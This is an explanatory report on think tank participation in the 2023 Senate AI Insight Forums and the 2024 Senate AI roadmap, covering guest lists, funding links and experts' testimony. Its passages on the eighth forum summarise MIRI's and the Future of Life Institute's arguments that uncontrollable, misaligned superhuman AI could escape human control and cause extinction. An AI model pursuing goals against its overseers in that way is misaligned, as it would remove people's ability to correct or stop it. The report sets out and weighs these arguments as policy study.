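# Think tanks in the Senate AI Insight Forums and the May 2024 AI roadmap

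## What were the AI Insight Forums, and which think tanks were invited?

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door meetings on artificial intelligence policy held in the United States Senate between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The hosts were Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four senators invited company executives, academics, union leaders, civil rights advocates and think tank researchers to answer questions. On 15 May 2024, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, they published a 31-page roadmap for AI legislation, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on the forums.

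Think tanks, meaning organisations whose main work is policy research and advice, filled 23 of the 174 seats listed in the roadmap's appendix. The list shows who had the chance to be heard, but not whether their advice shaped the document.

### Why Schumer wanted more than hearings

Schumer began with three private briefings for senators only, which he announced in a letter to colleagues on 6 June 2023 (Schumer, 2023). They covered the state of AI, its frontier and its use by the military and intelligence agencies. On 21 June he set out the larger plan at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that specialises in national security.

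The plan described in the CSIS (2023) transcript had two parts, a set of principles called the SAFE Innovation Framework and the forums. Innovation was to be the "North Star", and the letters of SAFE stood for the conditions on it: security (of the country and of people's jobs), accountability for harmful uses, protection of democratic "foundations" such as elections, and explainability, a user's ability to learn why a system gave a particular answer.

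He had practical objections to hearings. Congress had decades of lawmaking on health or labour to build on but almost none on AI, and he said even experts were unsure which questions legislators should ask. In an ordinary hearing, witnesses read out opening statements and each member then gets five minutes, often on an unrelated issue. He argued that the technology would change before Congress could act at that pace, and that putting people who disagreed in one room might do "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills.

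Gregory Allen, who ran the AI centre at CSIS, questioned Schumer after his speech there and later attended the ninth forum. Schumer told Allen that his office had already consulted more than 100 groups while drafting the framework. Some think tanks may therefore have advised his office before the first forum, in conversations that left no public record.

### What happened in the room

The first forum was scheduled to last at least six hours, according to Axios (2023), with the four hosts asking the guests guided questions while other senators could not speak or ask questions. Fortune (2023) reported that each technology leader got three minutes on a topic of their choice. Later forums were shorter. At the sixth, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Sixth AI Insight Forum*, gave privacy and liability an hour each, with a different pair of hosts in charge of each hour.

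The fourth forum had two hours for sixteen guests, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press. Dominique Harrison, listed in the appendix under the Brookings Institution, wanted to say more about bias in lending but had no time to raise her hand again.

The audience also changed after the first forum, which more than 65 senators attended. Besides the four hosts, Miller names two senators at the eighth forum, on severe risks from AI, and five at the ninth. Staff kept coming, and in *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023), Mike Capps, a software executive at the seventh forum, says he saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes. A think tank invited in November or December was therefore speaking mostly to the four hosts and to aides.

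Participants also submitted written statements, which Schumer's office posted online. From the second forum onward, the appendix links to a statement for 140 of the 143 names, including every think tank participant. It links to none for the first forum. So outsiders can read what most guests wrote, but they have to rely on short official summaries and interviews for what guests said aloud.

### Who had a seat

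The table is based on the AI Working Group's appendix. Under the narrow rule, a seat counts if the affiliation printed there is an organisation that exists mainly to produce policy research and advice. This count includes two bodies inside universities, the Hoover Institution at Stanford and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), because both work as think tanks. The last column adds organisations that combine policy research with substantial advocacy, litigation, or technical and social research.

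| Forum and date (2023) | Topic | Seats | Think tank participants, narrow rule | Added by a broader rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 13 September | Inaugural | 31 | Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project, SCSP) | None |
| 2: 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Alondra Nelson (Center for American Progress, CAP); Ylli Bajraktari (SCSP) | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology, CDT); Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) |
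| 3: 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Michael Strain (American Enterprise Institute, AEI); Patrick Gaspard (CAP); Robert Atkinson (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, ITIF) | None |
| 4: 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Dominique Harrison (Brookings) | None |
| 5: 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Ari Cohn (TechFreedom); Ben Ginsberg (Hoover); Jennifer Huddleston (Cato Institute); Jessica Brandt (Brookings); Kara Frederick (Heritage Foundation) | Lawrence Norden (Brennan Center for Justice) |
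| 6: 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Daniel Castro (Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF) | Mackenzie Arnold (Legal Priorities Project); Samir Jain (CDT) |
| 7: 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings); Zach Graves (Foundation for American Innovation) | None |
| 8: 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 | Hodan Omaar (ITIF); Huey-Meei Chang (CSET) | Janet Haven (Data & Society); Malo Bourgon (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) |
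| 9: 6 December | National security | 21 | Anna Puglisi (CSET); Eric Schmidt (SCSP); Gregory Allen (CSIS); Jack Shanahan and Michèle Flournoy (Center for a New American Security, CNAS) | Faiza Patel (Brennan Center) |
| Total | | 174 | 23 | 8 |

Think tanks held about 13 per cent of the seats under the narrow rule and about 18 per cent under the broader one. SCSP had the most, with four. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded it with Bajraktari in 2021. ITIF and Brookings had three each; CAP, CSET and CNAS had two each; and seven others had one each. The think tanks ranged politically from CAP on the left to Heritage on the right, but the spread was uneven by topic. Heritage, Cato, Hoover and TechFreedom were all at the elections forum, and the defence specialists were all at the last one.

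The choice of rule matters most for frontier risk, the danger of severe harm from the most capable general systems. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, the two bodies on the list best known for warning about this risk, are included only under the broader rule. A narrow count therefore makes the think tanks look less worried about loss of control than the wider group of policy organisations at the forums.

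The appendix lists no one from such prominent organizations as the RAND Corporation, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the AI Now Institute, the Center for AI Safety or the Center for AI and Digital Policy. These groups had other ways to reach Congress. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that RAND's Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, the month the forums opened, and that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had recently appeared before the House Science Committee.

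The sources disagree about how many people came. Miller counts 22 at the first forum, but the appendix lists 31. The nine extra names all appear to be second or third representatives of organisations already on the list, such as Meta's Nick Clegg alongside Mark Zuckerberg. A likely reason is that, according to Axios, Schumer had asked morning guests who could not stay for the afternoon to send a senior deputy. If so, Bajraktari probably held his first seat as a deputy, and SCSP received three invitations of its own, not four. Leaving out the same nine names also reduces the appendix's total from 174 seats to the 165 guests reported in Lazzaro. Five people appear twice, so the 174 seats belong to 169 individuals.

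The lists also differ on affiliations. Miller lists Nelson only as a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, which would lower the narrow count by one. Harrison appears there under the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, another think tank, so that seat still counts. Flournoy is listed first as managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm, and second as chair of CNAS. The two lists name different people for the Service Employees International Union and the American Association for Justice, neither of which is in the think tank count.

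### The quarrel over secrecy and balance

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses national AI policies, objected to closed-door meetings before the forums had a guest list. In June 2023 it wrote to Schumer about the senators-only briefings. In the letter, quoted by VentureBeat, it argued that Congress should work in the open and that the public should be told of any AI risks senators had learned about.

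Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticised the format of the forums. She told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023) that the Senate already had a way to hear from powerful companies in public hearings, where witnesses are sometimes under oath and senators can ask them hard questions. Republicans objected mainly to the guests. Josh Hawley said the additional invitations to labour and civil rights leaders were a way to soften the optics. In Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023), Lindsey Graham compared the meeting to consulting beer distributors about alcohol problems, and Marco Rubio said big companies favour regulation because only they can afford to deal with regulators.

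The hosts defended the format and the guest list. They wrote in their roadmap that senators acted as moderators so that experts could challenge one another candidly. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer called the first group "very balanced" and pointed to its sceptics from labour and civil rights organisations. Young asked critics to name who was missing. Rounds said that the executives were competitors who disagreed among themselves. Bernie Sanders, a critic of large corporations, saw nothing wrong with a private exchange of ideas.

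On balance, the critics were right about the first forum. Miller classes about 60 per cent of its attendees as public figures from well-known technology companies, and Rounds told reporters the next day that the aim was to gather as much information as possible from business. The later forums were more mixed. Of the 108 people Miller counted across the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (in which Miller includes think tanks and unions) and 14 from universities.

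The ninth forum again favoured industry. Miller calls it perhaps the least balanced of the series, with two civil society groups and one union as counterweights to technology and defence firms. Think tanks held five of its 21 seats, but Miller does not treat any of them as a counterweight, which seems fair for at least some of them. Schumer put his first few questions to Schmidt, who joined most of the industry guests in calling for more government money. A think tank affiliation is weak evidence that a participant was independent of the companies at the forum.

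The argument for candour is harder to test. Capps thought that closing the doors kept out politicians seeking a television moment and that the senators who came were there to learn, but this is one guest's favourable impression. Neither Young nor Rounds really answered Warren's point about questioning, as both replied about the guest list.

### Donors, fellows and the hosts' offices

Some think tanks at the forums shared a funder with staff in the hosts' offices. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for fellows through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given CSET $97 million in two grants and made several grants to CNAS. Tim Stretton of the Project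 On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because of the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Other critics feared a focus on long-term risks at the expense of present harms. Horizon replied that it does not screen applicants for belief in those risks or direct them to particular offices, and Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in placing them. CSET said it chooses its own research and recommendations, and CNAS said it takes no institutional positions. Heinrich's office said the senator decides policy, and Young's said its fellow had limited involvement in AI. Rounds's office did not respond.

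Technology companies had a similar link to Senate offices. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money for six new AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who went to offices including those of Heinrich and Rounds. All five companies had people at the first forum. The association said the firms had no say in choosing or placing fellows. Zach Graves, who spoke for the Foundation for American Innovation at the seventh forum, disliked corporate money in such programmes but considered fellowships a valuable stopgap while Congress would not pay for its own experts.

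Neither report shows that a fellow chose any guests or drafted any of the roadmap. Open Philanthropy's grants don't predict who got a seat, either. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in April and May 2023 but had no one at any forum, and Schmidt's own think tank had the most seats.

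## What did think tank experts tell the senators?

Think tank experts disagreed most sharply at the eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December 2023, which Schumer devoted to long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". They made their arguments and requests in written statements of up to five pages.

### The p(doom) question

Schumer began by giving all 17 participants thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. P(doom) is researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. One participant told Axios that the answers varied widely and that some people declined to give one (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). Schumer would not give his own number.

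The answers participants later described ranged from zero to double digits. Malo Bourgon of MIRI gave a figure in the double digits but told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered. He would find the odds of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) or Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) unacceptable. Hodan Omaar of ITIF gave no number and put AGI in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do.

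Russell also said that a number of people had answered zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest". This is one participant's recollection, and Russell had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. Even if it is accurate, a financial interest is a reason to check those people's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. His account does fit the tone of at least one investor, Andrew Ng of AI Fund, who referred to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in the title of his written statement. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had an even larger financial stake, and in May 2023 they had endorsed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

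Omaar told Miller that participants also discussed whether companies were raising alarm to win rules that would keep out competitors. Others said the group quickly dismissed the idea.

### Two sceptics with different remedies

In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in a widely read Financial Times article. She thought religious language polarised the debate and hindered good-faith work on the risks. She compared fears about AI to earlier fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Some physicists had written papers on whether such experiments could create black holes or destroy the Earth, and the press amplified the fear. The collider caused no disaster, and she argued that halting the research would have been a mistake.

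But Omaar said legislators still had to prepare for AGI, because experts disagreed about it and no legislator could know who was right. In theory, she said, it could cause existential harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or wider disruption, such as a breakdown of nuclear deterrence. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it and plan whom to alert if someone built it. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to the institute.

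She had doubts about the main alternative, an expert panel on AI like the one that assesses climate science. Eric Schmidt had helped to promote the idea. Climate scientists understand the mechanisms they study, she wrote, but AI safety research is so young that a panel might reach only a brittle consensus. The same point weakens her collider analogy, because physicists could check the fear that a collider would create a black hole against a well-tested theory, and by her own account nobody has an equivalent for AI.

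In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) said Congress should start with the harms AI was already causing. Her research institute, Data & Society, studies the social effects of data-driven technology. She pointed to racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. She called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Governments that acted against nuclear proliferation had clear evidence of what the weapons did to people, but she saw no equivalent evidence of an existential threat from AI. She accepted that doomsday was possible but did not think it should be the main focus of policy.

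Haven asked Congress to require testing, evaluation and reporting, along with human oversight and the option of not using a system that proved unsafe or violated people's rights. She argued that the same rules would also reveal new dangers, and gave the example of research on whether generative AI could help people make poisons and bioweapons. This is a good argument for testing but a weaker one for putting present harms first, because someone has to worry about bioweapons before testing for them, and a law written for hiring or benefits software would not necessarily require that test.

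She also questioned the forum's use of "alignment", which in the technology industry usually means making AI behave as its developers intend. A system could be fully aligned with a malign government, or with a company's pursuit of profit at society's expense. She wanted Congress to make developers consult affected communities throughout a system's life, even when that meant putting business interests second.

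### The case for licensing

Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people would lose control of very capable AI by default, even if nobody meant any harm. He expected developers to build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and reported that a growing number of researchers thought this increasingly likely within a decade. He did not expect progress to stop at the human level, since machines had gone well past it in chess and other tasks.

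Bourgon then argued that developers "grow" modern AI through training more than they design it, and that they cannot interpret the trillions of numbers inside the finished system. He said they therefore have no reliable way to give it goals that suit people. Humans drove other species to extinction without hating them, because their goals conflicted, and Bourgon expected something similar from machines smarter than us. He thought human extinction was the most likely result if such machines arrived before researchers had solved alignment. He did not think the systems of 2023 posed an existential threat.

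Bourgon's argument is weakest where it moves from developers' ignorance to probable extinction. If developers can't predict what a system will pursue, a disaster is possible. To show that it is likely, Bourgon relied on the comparison with other species and on MIRI's judgement that alignment was nowhere near solved. A senator could doubt that extinction was likely and still be troubled by how little developers understood.

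He first asked for measures that Congress could take fairly soon. Companies would have to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which could halt development in a national security emergency. A registry would record where advanced AI chips were, who owned them and what they were for. Ideally, a new federal office would license the most advanced AI development. Eventually, he wanted an international coalition whose members agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI, even in their governments and militaries, until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe.

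Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, had made a similar case at the second forum six weeks earlier. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that narrow systems and controllable general ones could deliver nearly all the benefits people hoped for, so companies had no need to build "uncontrollable" superintelligence. He made five recommendations:

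1. Require independent audits and a licence before anyone deploys a highly capable general system or a narrow system for high-risk uses. Developers would have to prove safety, and uncontrollable systems would get no licence until adequate protocols existed.
2. Set mandatory cybersecurity standards for advanced AI developers, and make people register large purchases or leases of computing power and large training runs.
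3. Create a central federal authority to monitor and regulate general-purpose AI.
4. Make developers of advanced general systems liable for the harm those systems cause.
5. Spend more on safety research, risk measurement and countermeasures against misuse.

Tegmark argued that regulation protects innovation. He wrote that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned the public against nuclear power, and that the United States then authorised no new plants for more than 30 years. Better oversight might have prevented both the accident and the backlash. But in defining superintelligence, Tegmark wrote that people "by definition" could not control systems so far beyond them, which assumes the point Bourgon tried to prove.

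After the second forum, Tegmark complained to FedScoop of "a great unwillingness" to discuss large-scale risks or AGI at all (*Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding*, 2023). He said that only he had really raised the subject and that another speaker had explicitly opposed discussing it. The official topic that day was innovation. Schumer held a separate session on existential risk in December, but Tegmark was not a guest.

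### The calibration problem

Huey-Meei Chang attended the eighth forum for CSET and wrote her statement with her colleague William Hannas. Both had worked for the CIA on Chinese scientific publications. Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, described the "calibration problem" of deciding how fast the United States should develop AI and how much risk it should accept. The answer depends partly on how fast China is developing it, and they argued that the US government had no reliable way to find out.

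Other researchers had argued that the American lead was large enough to allow a temporary slowdown for safety. Hannas and Chang thought this reasonable but asked how long the lead would last. They cited a July 2023 study in which top Chinese language models were already close behind Western ones. China could also gain by applying other countries' inventions or acquiring them, legally or not. And it was funding routes to AGI other than large language models, most of which American observers had not examined.

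They estimated that the United States probably had fewer than 100 analysts with the language skills to follow Chinese science and technology. They wrote that China had some 100,000 people tracking foreign science, in a system that dates from 1956 and relies entirely on open sources. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger covers a whole information service and the smaller covers only specialists on a single country. Still, the gap would be wide even if either number were far off.

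They asked for a national centre to monitor rivals' AI progress from open sources. CSET researchers had proposed one in 2020, and congressional committees had liked the idea but struggled over which part of government should be responsible for it.

Better information about China would show how much time the United States had to make AI safe, but not how long that would take. Hannas and Chang admitted that they had no solution to the safety problem. They also considered letting China move first as dangerous as safety problems in the narrow sense, so evidence of a close race might lead senators to accept more risk.

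### Where the positions conflict

These proposals overlap more than the p(doom) answers suggest. Haven, Bourgon and Tegmark all wanted mandatory testing before deployment. Haven wanted it for a broad range of AI uses, while Bourgon focused on the most advanced systems, but one law could cover both. A licensing office could use Omaar's tests for AGI to identify systems that needed closer attention. The Chinese monitoring centre might also help Bourgon's coalition, although published papers probably wouldn't reveal a secret training run.

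Omaar and Bourgon disagree about when to act. Her institute would raise the alarm once somebody had built AGI. Bourgon thinks that could be too late and that the government needs the power to stop development beforehand. If he is wrong, his licensing system would hold back useful technology to prevent a danger that never existed.

Haven and Russell disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Haven wanted evidence of an existential threat before lawmakers made it their priority. Russell told Miller in an interview that people could be sceptical about the risk only if they knew how to control such systems, and that nobody in the room had claimed to know. His standard is better suited to a danger that might leave no second chance. Haven's keeps Congress from spending its limited time on whichever scenario sounds most frightening, and the harms she listed were already affecting people.

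The experts' views on China are the hardest to reconcile. Bourgon wanted a halt that applied even to militaries, while Hannas and Chang feared losing the lead to China. The three could agree on a slowdown only if it also bound China, or if the United States was confident of staying ahead.

Attendees described a clear divide over the size of the risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) nonetheless named several points on which he thought everyone could agree, including that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. This was his summary as host rather than the result of a vote, and it left out Haven's objection that technical alignment does not settle whose values a system should serve.

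### Defence: faster adoption and one dissent

That afternoon's forum on national security was less divided. The think tank specialists mostly wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and they blamed its bureaucracy for the delay.

Allen, in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, drew on his time as strategy director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The military did not need to wait for a breakthrough, he wrote, because its rules and processes were a bigger obstacle than the technology. He made four requests:

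- **Shared infrastructure.** Each weapons programme usually pays for its own computing, which leaves headquarters full of systems that struggle to exchange data. Congress should fund common platforms, as the Air Force had done with one called Platform One.
- **A few priorities.** The Pentagon should choose a small number of important uses, such as cheap autonomous systems that it can afford to lose in battle, and give them formal programmes with their own budgets.
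- **Feedback from users.** Rules on requirements and spending make it hard for commanders in the field to give developers data and advice. Congress should loosen them.
- **Careers.** The services should promote people for AI skills and stop wasting experts' time on fights with the bureaucracy.

Michèle Flournoy of CNAS, a former under secretary of defence, had much the same first priority. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported beforehand that she would call for a "common digital infrastructure system" with cloud computing, data standards and shared secure software. She told Miller that the forum also discussed a digital service academy and faster security clearances, and that nobody was proposing to adopt AI "willy nilly".

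Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general also affiliated with CNAS, had led the same Pentagon AI centre. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, Shanahan (2023) asked for "bigger AI bets" because funding did not match what defence leaders were saying about AI. He said the services would have to show that their requests fitted national strategy. He wanted weapons programmes to build AI in from the start. He called testing at least as important for AI as for other military equipment, and thought careful testing was compatible with speed.

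Shanahan also worried about a race in which each side, believing that the other was quickly developing military AI, might deploy untested systems. He proposed official and informal talks with China that would include defence specialists with practical AI experience. Like Hannas and Chang, he wanted continuous assessments of foreign progress, covering Russia as well as China. But he was more confident than they were about America's current position. He rejected the idea that it had lost the race and said China's military had similar trouble using AI at scale. Shanahan and Bourgon both supported talks and testing, but only Bourgon called for a slowdown.

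CSET's Anna Puglisi linked the two sessions because she had co-written the 2020 proposal for the monitoring centre that Hannas and Chang presented that morning. Her remarks at a separate Senate Energy Committee hearing suggest a similar concern. She said that China took "a holistic approach to developing technology" and that the problem went well beyond the Energy Department, as reported in CSET's *Senate Committee Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Competitiveness*.

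Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center dissented, objecting in *Statement of Faiza Patel* (2023) that security agencies were escaping the rules that Congress and President Biden had begun to set for other government uses of AI. A 2022 law exempted intelligence agencies entirely and excused the Defense Department from listing its uses of AI. Biden's executive order of October 2023 kept those exemptions and added another for "national security systems", and draft guidance from the White House budget office had similar exemptions.

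Much of Patel's evidence came from the government's own reviews. Intelligence officials had found that collecting visa applicants' social media names added "no value" to screening. The FBI had not tested how often its facial recognition system produced false matches, and federal auditors reported that almost all agents using a tool from Clearview AI had no training in it. Patel asked Congress to extend the general AI rules to security agencies, create independent oversight and pass a privacy law. She also wanted more public disclosure and better ways for people to challenge decisions made with AI.

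After the forum, Patel repeated the argument in *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, a Just Security article written with Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union. They would accept narrow, public modifications for specific security needs. They also wrote that the vast majority of technology executives and former officials at the forum had urged rapid adoption.

Patel's main examples were surveillance and policing at home, while the defence specialists, Allen and Shanahan, wrote about military operations. Their views were closest on testing, but Shanahan treated it as part of the Pentagon's own development process, and Patel wanted outsiders to check that agencies complied. Given the FBI's record, her case for outside checks is strong, at least for systems used on people in the United States.

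### Liability, elections and jobs

At the sixth forum, experts disagreed about Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project argued that the shield should not cover generative AI because chatbots create new content rather than just hosting other people's. Daniel Castro of ITIF compared generative AI to a search engine because both respond to users' requests and draw on information from third parties. According to Miller, ITIF wanted Congress to amend the law, partly because it feared that liability would discourage innovation. Tegmark had already called for developers to be liable even when their systems were responding to somebody else's prompt.

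Arnold has the better argument when a chatbot invents a false accusation, because no third party made the claim. Castro's comparison works better when the chatbot accurately repeats a source. Both wanted Congress to settle the question.

At the elections forum, Jennifer Huddleston of Cato said that existing law already covered many cases of voter intimidation, regardless of the technology used. She worried that mandatory labels for AI content might apply even to automatic captions on a political video. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center was more concerned about fake public participation. Bots had flooded a federal agency with comments against net neutrality rules in 2017, and he wanted government bodies to use better tests to distinguish people from bots.

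Michael Strain of AEI, Patrick Gaspard of CAP and Robert Atkinson of ITIF attended the third forum, on jobs. Miller reports that the unions there wanted a say over AI at work and a right to appeal its decisions to a human, but attributes no argument to the three think tank guests. After the innovation forum a week earlier, Alondra Nelson asked in an interview how government could steer AI towards public goals such as reducing inequality in healthcare. Miller lists her under the Institute for Advanced Study, while the roadmap's appendix lists her under CAP. SCSP's Ylli Bajraktari told FedScoop that participants at the same forum agreed that AI's immediate effect on work should be studied, perhaps through a national commission, which SCSP had already recommended. Young said in late November that he had expected more disagreement over how far government should protect workers, though he still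 thought labour would be among the most divisive issues.

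## How did the forums feed into the roadmap, and did think tanks think it took frontier risk seriously?

The roadmap has eight policy sections, one for each forum after the first, in the same order. They fill 16 of its 31 pages. In the appendix, the senators summarised each forum in a paragraph but named no speakers, so readers can't tell whose arguments the senators found persuasive.

In the roadmap, innovation takes up more than four pages, while elections and privacy share one. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations. In most of them, the senators encouraged committees to "consider" a law, "explore" a need or "review" a report. They were firmer about spending and privacy, and supported a "strong comprehensive" federal data privacy law. They cited six pending bills by number, all in the sections on innovation, the workforce and high-impact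 uses of AI. None were in the sections on AI risk and national security, which contain most of the frontier risk passages.

### Testimony and text

If a passage in the roadmap resembles what a think tank guest asked for, the guest may have influenced it. But the resemblance is weak evidence if people in Congress were already discussing the idea.

| Request at the forums | What the senators wrote | Earlier source of the idea |
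|---|---|---|
| Hannas and Chang (CSET): a national centre to track rivals' AI progress from open sources | Committees should consider legislation to strengthen the intelligence agencies' "ongoing" monitoring of adversaries' AI, including AGI | CSET researchers proposed the centre in 2020, and the agencies already did some monitoring |
| Allen (CSIS): military careers that reward AI skills | The Pentagon should further develop AI career paths and training, and committees should make it easier to join at senior levels | Section 230 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 covered career paths and training |
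| Omaar (ITIF): an institute to define AGI and develop tests for it | Committees should define AGI with experts' help and estimate its likelihood and risks | The senators cited none |
| Bourgon (MIRI) and Tegmark (Future of Life Institute): federal licences for the most advanced AI | Nothing | Licensing proposals at a Senate hearing in May 2023 |

The passage on monitoring covers the same subject as CSET's request but offers a different remedy. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group acknowledged intelligence agencies' existing work and asked committees to make sure it continued. The mention of AGI may well come from CSET's testimony. But if the senators had fully accepted that the government had no reliable way to measure China's progress, they would probably have asked for more than an expansion of that work.

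Congress had passed the law on military AI careers about four years before Allen testified, so he can't have been the original source. His influence is more plausible on the part about senior appointments, for which the senators cited no earlier law. They also wanted to help Pentagon programmes share data and "reduce silos", which is close to what Allen and Flournoy had put first, but the same list of defence priorities included Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an existing Pentagon effort to connect the armed services' sensors and commanders. Of the other ideas Flournoy had reported from the ninth forum, the senators supported quicker security clearances for AI specialists but did not mention a digital service academy.

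The evidence of influence is strongest for Omaar. Her request and the roadmap's AGI passage both start from disagreement among experts and put a definition first. But Schumer's p(doom) question shows that the hosts were already interested in AGI, and anyone who heard the answers might have concluded that the Senate needed a definition. The senators also gave the job to committees rather than to the institute she had proposed.

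Senators and witnesses had already discussed licensing, along with audits and new federal regulators, at a Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). The roadmap also left out Patel's main request, to bring security agencies under the general rules for government AI. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Tech Policy Press that the roadmap had "virtually nothing" to require safeguards for AI used in surveillance, watchlists or border searches.

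### The frontier risk passages

In the roadmap, the senators called the eighth forum and the matching policy section "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", a milder title than Schumer's "doomsday scenarios". Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* reported that the senators did not mention extinction risks. The senators did not use the word "extinction", but they referred to "potential doomsday scenarios" in the introduction and to "catastrophic and existential risks" in the appendix.

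In their summary of the eighth forum, the senators wrote that participants "varied substantially" in their concern about those risks. Some were very optimistic, and others were quite worried about severe harm. The participants agreed on the need for more research, including standard baselines for assessing risk. Several also argued, as Haven did, that work on present harms would better prepare the country for later ones.

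In the roadmap's matching policy section, the four senators asked for legislation to advance research on "the risks posed by various AI system capabilities". They did not mention alignment or speed, which Schumer had stressed at the end of the forum.

Their main proposal was a capabilities-based risk regime, meaning rules triggered by what a system can do. They noted that forum participants had suggested other triggers, such as the amount of computation used in training, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or how the system is used. Under a computation rule, a developer would face scrutiny for a very large training run. Under a use rule, the same model would face requirements only when somebody applied it to, say, hiring or medicine. A capabilities rule would cover any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, whatever its size or intended purpose.

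Because such a regime depends on the quality of its tests, the senators told committees to explore "proxy metrics" for capabilities that tests could not yet measure directly. They also wanted the rules to change as research improved, protect companies' proprietary information and allow for continued innovation.

Haven, Bourgon and Tegmark had wanted to require pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. The roadmap only encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". It called for committees to develop "an analytical framework" for deciding when the law should make testing compulsory.

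The remaining frontier risk passages are in the national security section:

- Committees should define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and base policy on that analysis. The senators recognised "significant" uncertainty about AGI and said there was no widespread agreement on a definition.
- Committees should develop a framework for deciding "when, or if" to put export controls on powerful AI systems.
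- They should also decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The suggested model was the Energy Department's treatment of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets.

The classification idea is the most drastic in the document. It could turn a private company's product into a state secret, which in some respects would go further than the licences the senators had left out. But the senators asked only for a framework. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorted the recommendations into funding, legislation and further study, and put all three national security items in the last group.

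### Too much doom or too little?

Think tanks that opposed heavy regulation mostly liked the roadmap, although one of their researchers thought it took frontier risk too seriously. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) includes a response from Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He praised the proposals on talent and on measuring AI's economic effects, but objected to provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". His examples were new export control powers and secrecy rules modelled on those for nuclear weapons.

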